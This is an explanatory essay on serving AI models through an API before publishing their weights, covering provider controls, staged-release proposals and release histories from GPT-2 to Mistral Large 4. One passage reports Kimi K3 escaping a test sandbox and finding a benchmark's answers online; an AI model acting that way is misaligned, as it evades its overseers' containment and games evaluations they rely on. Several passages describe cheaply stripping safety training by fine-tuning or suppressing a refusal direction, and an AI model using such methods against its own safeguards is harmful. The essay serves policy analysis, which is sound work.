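# Serving an AI model through an API before releasing its weights: what the waiting period can show

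## Why the order of release matters

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Any computer with enough memory to hold the weights can use them to answer prompts. A company that has trained a model can let the public use it in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own machines and accept requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, which makes the model an open-weight model. Some developers first serve the model through an API for some weeks or months, a period called a closed window, and watch what happens before deciding whether to publish the weights.

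"Open-weight" is narrower than "open source", though people often use the terms interchangeably. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, as Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. Developers offer different degrees of access. Midjourney v7, an image generator, is available only through its maker's application. Other people's software can use Anthropic's Claude 4 through an API, and OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5, which means training it further on their own examples. The weights of Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 can be downloaded. Most steps from one level of access to the next are small, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the critical boundary at the point where the weights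 become public, because the developer's remaining controls work only before then.

Concern about releasing model weights is not new. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Models now have more capabilities that can be misused. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

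### What a provider gives up on publication

While a model runs only on its provider's machines, every request has to pass through them, and all the provider's powers follow from that. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) and Zhang describe largely the same powers.

| Power | While the provider alone holds the weights | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Log | It can record requests and answers and search them for misuse | It sees nothing of what happens on other people's machines |
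| Filter | Separate programs can block harmful requests and answers | Anyone who runs the model can leave the filters out |
| Ban | It can check who its users are, limit their use and close accounts | No account stands between the user and the model |
| Update | A fix reaches every user at once | It can publish a better version, which nobody has to adopt |
| Withdraw | It can switch the model off or go back to an earlier one | Copies already downloaded go on working |

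*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the model excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch.

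Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one safeguard that remains when its weights are released, but it is cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. In another experiment it cites, researchers removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API, so withholding the weights does not guarantee that the protections stay in place either. But a provider that discovers such an attack on its own service can block that method.

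The loss of control has some limits. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, although determined users will look for a copy elsewhere. Large models also need expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, even at reduced precision, cost $200,000 or more, though users can rent machines instead. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication if applied at the right chokepoints. These obstacles all slow people down to some extent, but none of them restores the developer's ability to see how people use the model.

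Supporters of open weights agree with their critics that the original developer cannot control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) shepherded concedes both points. According to Willison, in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies signed it. The letter argues that prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need capable models too.

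### Why this troubles a policy of waiting for evidence

A company can publish a model's weights after a period of holding them back, but it cannot take them back once they are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of the subject. The framework has some authority on this point because Z.ai, one of the two organisations behind it, is a Chinese developer of open-weight models. VentureBeat's *Mira Murati says her startup Thinking Machines will release new product* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also acknowledged the irreversibility when the company delayed its own open-weight model in 2025.

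The asymmetry does not by itself show that waiting is worthwhile. Waiting is useful only if the developer could learn something that would change its decision about releasing the weights. If it will release them regardless of what it finds, or has no way to learn anything during the API-only period, waiting only delays the release.

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. A wait-and-see policy leaves open-weight releases unrestricted while officials collect evidence, and restricts them only if the evidence calls for it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended roughly this in 2024. American practice still leans that way. The federal guidelines for checking new frontier models reportedly exempt open-weight models made by US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

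Waiting for evidence of harm before restricting a model works poorly once its weights are public. Somebody misuses the model, investigators eventually notice the harm and trace it to that model, and then the government acts. By then copies are widespread, so a new rule can bind the next release but does little about the model that was misused. The same policy is sensible for many other products because they can be recalled, as when a regulator finds that a car's brakes are faulty.

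Releasing a model's weights makes misuse harder to notice as well as harder to respond to. Casper and colleagues stress how difficult it is to track where open-weight models spread and what people do with them, since no central point records their use. An official who hears of no serious misuse therefore cannot easily tell whether there was none or whether nobody was in a position to see it.

Wait-and-see can still work if capabilities rise gradually and the first harms are small, because a government can then learn from one generation of models and restrict the next. It can also learn from closed models, which reach a given level of capability some months before open-weight models do and whose providers keep logs. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable closed systems as an indirect signal. The policy fails if the first clear evidence is a catastrophe, or if the model that causes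 it is already so dangerous that nobody would need a more dangerous one to do harm.

An API-only period is meant to let a provider observe how outsiders use a model before releasing its weights, which cannot be undone. During this period, the provider can still log use, ban users and withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues recommend gradual access because it allows a developer to watch for unexpected uses and revise both its safeguards and its release plans. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones of risk, and their options for the middle zone include hosting the model by API while the developer evaluates whether to release the weights.

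### Three things a window may yield

People defend an API-only period before releasing a model's weights because it may produce evidence about misuse, give the developer time to change the model, and give everyone else time to prepare. These purposes are easy to confuse, but they need different arrangements, and a period can serve one without serving the others.

A developer gets evidence about misuse by giving access to people it did not choose. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines, proposes monitored access for the general public before the weights are released, in order to assess the misuse that might appear once the controls are removed. A tightly guarded service is poorly suited to this, because every filter that protects the public during the waiting period also hides some of what people would do without it. Casper and colleagues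 observe that a developer using a fine-tuning API as a step towards open weights will typically not want to restrict what customers train on, since it wants to see realistic misuse.

Serving a model through an API first gives the developer time to change it, but this time is useful only for changes that will still work after the weights are released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users of an open-weight model can trivially disable any safeguard outside the model, so a better API filter would not help. More refusal training helps a little. The most durable measure so far is to remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities.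 But the developer has to filter the data before or during the main training run, and may discover a flaw in the filtering only after the run is over. Fixing it may then require retraining from scratch. In a waiting period of a few weeks, the developer can learn that a model needs retraining but probably won't have time to do it.

Releasing a model through an API first gives others time to prepare, even if the developer makes no changes to the model. If the model is good at finding security flaws, software makers can use it to find and patch flaws in their products before attackers have it. Thinking Machines compares this to the private notice that security researchers give a software vendor before they publish a flaw. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours making such a period mandatory, perhaps through an API, if open models catch up with closed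 ones. Its author wants the length fixed in advance, fearing that bureaucracy would otherwise bog down the process. A fixed length lets defenders plan around a date, but it is less suited to gathering evidence because the period may end before the developer has learned anything.

When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it announced a two-week delay before publishing the weights so that it could test and strengthen its controls, and it first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This is a sensible way to give defenders a head start, but it reveals almost nothing about what criminals would do with the model, because vetted security firms are very unlikely to misuse it. A provider could also make the opposite mistake by opening its API to everyone and collecting a rich record of misuse while no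 defender patches anything. Thinking Machines acknowledges that defences improve when more people can work with a capable model, but that wider access also lets more people abuse it.

### Risk compared with what?

Developers have to judge what the waiting period shows in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Thinking Machines assessed the marginal risk of Inkling, an open-weight model it released in July 2026, by training versions of it to comply with harmful requests and testing them on tasks involving weapons and hacking. These versions gave no new help with the tasks and were comparable to open-weight models that anyone could already download. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. That conclusion does not rule out someone using Inkling to do harm.

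Marginal risk is the risk that releasing the weights would add to what people can already do with other tools. Many fraud attempts in the logs from the waiting period are weak evidence of marginal risk if the same users could have turned to another model that afternoon, but a single user who gets help that nothing else would have given may matter a great deal. The marginal risk of release also falls if a competitor publishes an equally capable model during the waiting period.

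The choice of baseline can change how much risk a release appears to add. A developer may compare its model only with those that can already be downloaded, as Thinking Machines did, or with closed models too, as Tse and colleagues suggest. Including closed models makes a new release look less risky, but this can mislead, because monitoring and account bans limit what an attacker can do with a closed model and don't apply to a downloaded one. Bengio and colleagues also point out that increases in risk that look acceptable one at a time can add up. If each of ten successive releases raised some risk by 5 per cent over the one before, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but the risk would end up about 63 per cent higher than at the start.

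### Neighbouring practices

A temporary API-only period looks the same to users as permanent API-only access, but the provider intends to use what it learns differently. A company that never means to publish the weights uses its logs to run the service better, and it can correct a mistake next month. During a temporary period, the same logs inform a decision about releasing the weights. Because a release cannot be reversed, the logs have to support a prediction about what will happen once the provider has no controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions on a model with strong hacking skills with the standing requirement at OpenAI and Anthropic that organisations register to use their most capable such models. A company can still change its mind about a closed model at any time. A temporary period can also end in a decision to withhold the weights, and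 if that outcome is ruled out, the period only delays the release.

Before it released Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access to look for problems, and carried out the fine-tuning study described above. Laboratory testing of this kind doesn't require any public use of the model. For some dangers it is the better method, because testers can remove the safeguards and go straight to the worst case. But testers try only the misuses they have thought of, so their work can't show how uninvited users will behave. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A waiting period on an API adds observations of users with their own purposes, although a few quiet weeks don't prove that a model is safe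 either.

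## The stages proposed between first access and public weights

Proposals for staged release gradually let more people use a model and let them do more with it. Thinking Machines published the fullest recent proposal in a July 2026 statement. Access would begin with a limited group who send prompts through an API, then widen to the general public, and may eventually reach open weights. Between prompting and open weights, customers could use hosted fine-tuning to train their own version of the model on the provider's machines. Vetted safety researchers would also get white-box access, which lets them examine the model's weights and internal calculations as well as its answers.

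These steps can come in different orders. A company could let a few trusted security teams fine-tune a model months before it lets the public send a prompt, and Thinking Machines says explicitly that its stages are not a fixed sequence. The steps are easiest to understand when ordered by how much power they give the user.

### Prompting, first by invitation and then for everyone

In the first stage, the provider gives access only to partners it chooses. Thinking Machines would start with defenders, the people who protect computer systems, and cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a precedent. The partners can send prompts and read the answers, but they cannot change the model. They use it to find and patch weaknesses in their own systems, and the provider learns what the model can do when experts use it.

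The provider can record every exchange and end any partner's access. It can also change or withdraw the whole model with little disruption, because few people depend on it yet. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write safety standards, lists this among the advantages of starting small. Any fault in the model will probably do less harm than it would after a wide release.

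When the API opens to the public, the provider no longer chooses its users, but it can still log their activity and close accounts. It hopes to learn about uses that neither its staff nor its partners thought of. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of a language model that is unexpectedly good at giving convincing medical advice, although nobody designed it for that or checked whether the advice was right. They suggest looking for such surprises in publications and online forums as well as in API traffic.

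How the public gets access also affects what the provider learns. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) separates hosted access, through a website or chat application, from API access. A website mostly lets people enter prompts and see the outputs, while an API lets outsiders run systematic tests. For example, researchers used OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of its GPT-3 models. A provider that offers only a chat application during the waiting period will get less help from outside researchers.

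### Hosted fine-tuning

Users who can only send prompts cannot change the model's weights. If the model refuses a request, they can only reword the request or look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusal. With fine-tuning, the provider's computers adjust the weights a little at a time until the model's answers resemble the customer's examples, and the customer then sends prompts to the altered version. Thinking Machines runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker. Its customers supply their own data, write their own training loop and choose the loss function, the formula that scores how far the model's output is from what they want.

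Hosted fine-tuning is much closer to open weights than prompting is, because fine-tuning is one of the main things an attacker would do with a downloaded model. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. They estimate that even against a model that resists thousands of training steps, the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tse and colleagues add that testing a model only through its inputs and outputs gives a lower bound on its worst behaviour. The model could behave worse than it did in the tests, so a tester who gets only refusals has learned little about what it would do after retraining.

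Even so, a customer of a hosted service never holds the weights, so they cannot run the model where nobody keeps a log, and they lose their altered version if the provider closes the account. They can use only the kinds of training that the interface supports. Casper and colleagues list several other ways to weaken a model's safeguards, including pruning, which deletes some of the weights, and merging the model with another. An attacker generally needs the weights for these.

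Hosted fine-tuning also prevents customers from passing a modified model on to others. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four levels, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's, and note that the levels interact. Once the weights are public, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users who could not have done it themselves. The provider of a hosted service can watch a skilled team remove the safeguards but cannot learn how far the modified model would have spread.

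The proposals differ on how much the provider should block at this stage. Thinking Machines lists the provider's ability to maintain guardrails as one advantage of hosting. Casper and colleagues, who expect the developer to leave the training data unrestricted, argue that malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data. This seems too optimistic, since a customer who fears a ban or the police has a reason to hide even if the provider blocks nothing. A provider without filters also helps some people build harmful models on its own computers. One compromise would be to accept any training data but filter the resulting models' outputs, so that the provider could see what people try to build without giving them full use of it.

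Fine-tuning has a separate purpose when only vetted defenders can use it. Thinking Machines wants them to build protective tools. It cites the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which the winners fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. This is a good reason to give defenders early access, but the provider learns little about misuse from it.

### White-box access and the final step

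White-box access gives a small group of researchers much of what the public would get from a download. They can inspect the numbers that the model computes while producing an answer, change them and see what happens. The provider hopes to learn how the model's safeguards fail and how capable it could become in dangerous fields. Thinking Machines points to earlier discoveries that researchers could remove a model's refusals by suppressing a single direction in its internal activity, and that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. Tse and colleagues want auditors to have full access before a release because attackers will be able to modify the model directly.

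As Thinking Machines itself says, those discoveries were possible only because researchers could study open weights. Anyone with an idea could try it. A vetting scheme admits fewer people, who will probably find fewer flaws, so a white-box stage with no reported problems is weaker evidence of safety than a similar period of open research with none.

What the provider can see and revoke depends on where the researchers do their work, which Thinking Machines does not specify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes two arrangements. In a sandbox, researchers experiment with the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. This preserves the provider's control but rules out some of the most useful white-box work. In a verified-access programme, credentialed researchers download the weights under security rules, much as medical researchers apply for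 data from UK Biobank. The provider can refuse further downloads, but it has no reliable way to get a copy back. Solaiman had already warned that gated downloads are unreliable because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot fully monitor whether they pass on the files. A single leak would make the weights public before the developer had decided to release them.

Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to hand over a model without giving up control of it. In split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the provider's servers. If the provider keeps only a small part, attackers can easily reconstruct it. The two parts also have to exchange data for every token, which makes the model slow. A developer could instead publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing tools for this are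 practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, according to its 2026 model card. Neither method is ready to serve as a stage for a frontier model.

At the final stage, anyone can download the weights and do anything with them, and the developer can no longer monitor their use or revoke access. It can still learn a little about how people use them. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring the modified versions that people upload to public hosting sites and building a fingerprint into the weights so that investigators can trace a modified copy to its source, though a determined user can defeat such fingerprints. The developer can apply what it learns only to its next release.

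### What the proposals leave blank

Several documents besides the Thinking Machines statement describe similar stages. Because they draw on each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Casper and colleagues cite Solaiman, and Tse and colleagues cite both Casper and colleagues and Thinking Machines. Solaiman, like Gipiškis and colleagues, mainly describes the available options, while the others recommend a course of action.

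| Source | Length of the window | Who decides | What would stop progress | Is release the default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman (2023) | Set in advance, with no standard figure | The developer, ideally with outside expertise | Blank | Yes, once a staged release has begun |
| Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) | "A period" | The developer | Doubt that systemic risk is minimal | No |
| Özcan and colleagues (2025) | Blank | Developers, using thresholds from safety institutes | Failure to show that release is safe | For most models, but not for the most dangerous |
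| Casper and colleagues (2026) | Blank | The developer | Blank | Mostly assumed, though plans may change |
| Thinking Machines (2026) | Blank, but stages should move quickly | The company | Promised for a later document | No, though greater openness is the aim |
| Tse and colleagues (2026) | Blank | The developer, with outside audits for the most capable models | Crossing a "red line" | Only for models in the lowest zone of risk |

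No proposal gives a number of weeks. Solaiman comes closest, saying that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. Thinking Machines worries that if the stages move too slowly, newer models will make what defenders have learned out of date. Both are right, and a window long enough for the research may well be too long for the defenders. Z.ai had set itself two weeks for GLM-5.3, but the framework it later published with Concordia AI does not require that or any other fixed period.

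Almost every proposal leaves the decision to the developer. Özcan and colleagues object that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish. In 2025, Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek offered for download an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. R1 may not have been as dangerous, since general benchmarks are a poor measure of help with weapons, but nobody outside the two companies had to check. Özcan and colleagues therefore want government safety institutes to develop common thresholds, though they concede that the institutes have different priorities and that the future of the American one was uncertain.

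The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, provides some outside oversight. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists staged access among the measures that companies may use to reduce an unacceptable risk. Under the Code, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and report their measures to the EU's AI Office. They also run lighter evaluations along the way, at trigger points that each company chooses and justifies. These can include a change in who has access. Regulators can therefore follow the process, but the Code does not specify when a company may move from an API to open weights.

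The proposals also disagree about how safe a model has to be. Gipiškis and colleagues want developers to publish weights only if they are confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk, meaning risk to society at large. Thinking Machines released Inkling because its tests suggested no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. If those existing models are dangerous, a new one could easily meet this standard and still pose more than minimal systemic risk. Özcan and colleagues are the strictest, saying that a model that cannot be released safely must not be released at all. Thinking Machines says a refusal may be temporary, because a model that is too risky today can become less risky as defences improve.

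Tse and colleagues propose the most explicit rule for stopping. If a model crosses a red line, the developer must suspend its release until the model has been evaluated again. But they want developers to set the thresholds by weighing together where the model will run, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope, so two conscientious companies could look at the same evidence and disagree. They are more definite that thresholds should be stricter for open weights than for an API, because a capability that is tolerable with monitoring and bans may not be tolerable without them. They also tell developers to repeat the affected tests when the mode of release changes, so a good record at the API stage is not enough to justify publishing the weights.

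Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet settled what a developer needs to have found before widening access, or how much doubt the developer can accept. It also has not worked out which changes in a model's capability or accessibility should cause a pause, or how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions as it learns from Inkling and later models. Until it does, a company could follow the stages faithfully and still have no agreed way to tell whether it had learned enough to continue.

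## Windows that have been run, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, several developers have waited before publishing a model's weights. None followed all the stages that Thinking Machines and others later proposed. The waits lasted from about ten days to about a year. During that time, OpenAI studied how people might misuse its model, Moonshot AI prepared other companies to run one of its models, and Mistral was still training its model. In some cases, the model released for download was not the one people had been using.

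### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 was a text generator that OpenAI released in four stages in 2019, when software that could write coherent paragraphs was new. Each stage was a larger version, measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

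GPT-2's staged release did not use an API, because OpenAI had none until 2020. The public downloaded the smaller models, so OpenAI had no logs of how people used them and had to look elsewhere for signs of misuse. It also gave four research organisations access to the full model. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after fine-tuning.

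Some of the results favoured release. OpenAI reported that people in a Cornell survey gave text from the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The small difference between the two larger models made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full one. This was an early argument from marginal risk, since the full model was only slightly more convincing than one anybody could already download.

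Other results were less reassuring. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered this too inaccurate to use alone. In August, it had estimated that a practical detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

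In November, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no one using it for either. It admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. More than four years later, OpenAI (2024) gave a simpler account in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, saying that the absence of significant misuse gave it the confidence to publish the full weights.

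The 2019 documents show that OpenAI had other reasons too, including the Cornell survey. OpenAI also wanted to give future developers a complete example of a staged release, so it kept to its plan even though other groups had released larger language models since August. The absence of misuse was fairly weak evidence, because it concerned smaller models whose use OpenAI could not monitor.

The delay became less useful during the year as others built similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes an independent researcher who announced a replication and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI.

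Even so, OpenAI said publicly in August 2019 what could change its release plan, something later developers mostly have not done. It planned to release the full model within a few months, but a finding by one of its partners, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could have altered that plan.

### Stable Diffusion and the leak

Stability AI's staged release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in August 2022 went less smoothly. The company first let people use the model on its own service. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. The company also began giving the weights to approved researchers and promised a public release soon.

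According to Solaiman, someone leaked the weights 12 days after hosted access began. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates a related event to 17 August, when users of the message board 4chan reportedly obtained a leaked copy and made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. If both dates are right, hosted access began around 5 August. Stability AI published the weights itself on 22 August, the date of Willison's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* (2022).

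Stability AI said it had used data from the beta test to prepare for the release. According to its *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, it added a licence with rules on ethical and legal use, and a classifier that removes unwanted images. Users could easily adjust the classifier's settings, so it mostly protected people who wanted protection. The published model, version 1.4, had only a little more training than the version 1.3 that researchers had received, so the testers' experience probably still largely applied to it.

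After the leak, Stability AI no longer controlled the release of the weights. It is unclear where the leaked copy came from, but the company had already let approved researchers download the weights, so its own servers were not the only possible source. A provider that keeps the weights on its own machines throughout the window avoids the risk of a leak from researchers' copies, though it must still guard against theft.

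The deepfakes are harder to interpret. They suggest people began misusing the model within days of getting the weights, but the database has only one report of the incident, and some of the same people may have tried to make such images on the hosted service first.

### Moonshot AI's two short windows

The Beijing company Moonshot AI has twice served a model for less than two weeks before publishing its weights. It made Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, available through its applications and API in mid-July 2026, and immediately promised to release the full weights by 27 July. The *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* explains that the company waited because it was working with inference partners, which run models for their own customers, and with the maintainers of the open-source software involved, so that K3 would work reliably on other companies' machines.

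Chang (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that Moonshot released the weights on the date it had set. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, puts the launch on 17 July, so the window lasted ten days. Within three days, Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscriptions because it was short of computing capacity. For most of the window, it could therefore observe its existing customers but few new ones. People who had not subscribed by then could download the model about a week later.

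The shortage also helps explain why Moonshot wanted to publish quickly. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing the weights lets a developer draw on computing capacity that other companies have paid for. Moonshot could reach customers it lacked the capacity to serve while still selling access to its own API, and a longer window would have delayed this.

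In August, when its weights were already public, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a test sandbox and finding a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). By then, Moonshot could no longer withdraw the model. A longer window might have revealed the behaviour before the weights were released, but so might more testing before the launch, since K3 did this during a test and not while serving the public.

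Moonshot began serving Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, on 23 October. It set a deadline of 4 November for releasing the weights, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were out. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows the main run.

Moonshot took more care over hacking this time. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks and cybersecurity from the model's training data and practice tasks, while keeping general coding skills. It said it did not want to publish weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. It may also have been responding to China's proposal, a week earlier, to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware.

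On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the cuts and 33.3 per cent for the original K3. Removing the data therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and Moonshot published a model much better at hacking than the one it had published three months before. Moonshot's defence is that others had already gone further, and by its count DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent.

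Moonshot made these cuts while training the model, before any customer had used it, so the twelve days of public use contributed nothing to them. But the cuts still work after the weights are released, which makes them more useful than most of what a developer could do in twelve days.

### Muse Spark and the release of older models

Meta waited 71 days between offering Muse Spark 1.2 through its API and publishing the weights, about six times as long as either of Moonshot's windows. It announced the model on 5 August 2026 together with Muse Code, a programming agent (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that customers could use the model through Meta's API straight away. Meta published the weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open.

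The published model differed from the one Meta had been serving. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, explains that the open version received extra safety training because it would have to resist misuse without the guardrails of a hosted model. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that nobody outside Meta had used the published model during those ten weeks.

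Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) justified the release with the company's own evaluations, which found that the model met the thresholds in its safety framework. It did not mention anything Meta had learned from customers' use. Meta published detailed results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report for later, so outside experts could not check the complete case for release until it was too late to object.

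Meta also had a better model to sell by then, Muse Spark 1.3, which it released on 2 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish the new model's weights but still planned to publish those of version 1.2. A company in this position gives up less commercial value by publishing the older weights, because customers who want its best model still have to pay for it.

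Elon Musk's xAI has left longer gaps. It published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, about four months after it first offered the Grok chatbot, and those of Grok 2 in August 2025, about a year after that model launched. The Grok-1 release was the raw model from the main training run, not the version people had been chatting with. A year of service gives a provider far more evidence about misuse than ten days. But xAI had already replaced Grok 2 with newer models before publishing its weights, so the release looks more like giving away an old product than finishing a safety test.

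### Mistral Large 4

The window for Mistral Large 4 came closest to the recent proposals for staged access, because the French company Mistral combined a public preview with testing by selected experts. Mistral opened the preview API on 6 October 2026 and said the same day that it would publish the weights by the end of the month. It published them 23 days later, on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

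Anyone could try the public version, which Mistral moderated. Cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and government authorities received the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities so they could red-team it, which means attacking it or trying to misuse it to find its weaknesses. Their testing conditions were closer to those of a downloaded model, but not identical, because someone who has the weights can also retrain the model.

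In hacking tests, the preview model solved 93 per cent of the 40 exercises in Cybench, which are drawn from security competitions. It also scored 82 per cent, higher than any other model, on a test of reproducing a real software vulnerability and then patching it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero on the same test because they refused to do it.

Mistral treated this willingness as a selling point. People who defend software often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and a model that refuses to help is no use to them. That is a good argument, but attackers also need to reproduce flaws, and their requests can look identical to those of defenders. An important question for the testers was whether the model could help defenders without also helping criminals.

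Mistral answered mainly with a refusal rate. When it published the weights, it reported that the model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests taken from three public test sets, compared with about 95 per cent for the preview. It measured 94 per cent for Kimi K3, 87 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 51 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of malicious requests that Mistral's model did not refuse thus fell from about one in 20 to one in 30. This improvement is real but small, and it lasts only until somebody fine-tunes the model to stop refusing.

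Much of what Mistral learned from early users was about the product. Governments and businesses wanted more control over how long the model reasons before it answers, so Mistral added two shorter modes and made the longest one 50 per cent more efficient. Some customers were already using the model for automated penetration testing, in which software agents probe a company's own applications for ways to break in. The consultancy Booz Allen found that the model matched other leading models at detecting flaws in source code. This is useful evidence that the model can help defenders, but much weaker evidence about abuse, because a consultancy running its own benchmark is not trying to misuse the model.

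Meanwhile, Mistral kept training the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it does well. Three more weeks of this raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents that work through a computer's command line, from 28 to 41 per cent. The effect on its hacking skills is less clear. Stanciuc reports that the published model scored 79 per cent on CyberGym-E2E, apparently the same test on which the preview had scored 82 per cent. The three-point drop could easily be chance, and a model that has become much better at coding may have improved at kinds of hacking that this test does not cover.

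Training took three weeks, nearly the whole window, so the outside testers must have spent most of their time on earlier versions. They can have had the final version for only a few days, if at all. The public preview has the same problem as evidence, since most of its recorded use was of a model that Mistral had improved on before it published the weights.

Mistral could have avoided this by finishing the model before opening the window. But the extra training put it one point ahead of its open-weight competitors on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where GLM-5.3 scored 40 per cent. Mistral could have lost that lead if it had spent three weeks testing the model without training it.

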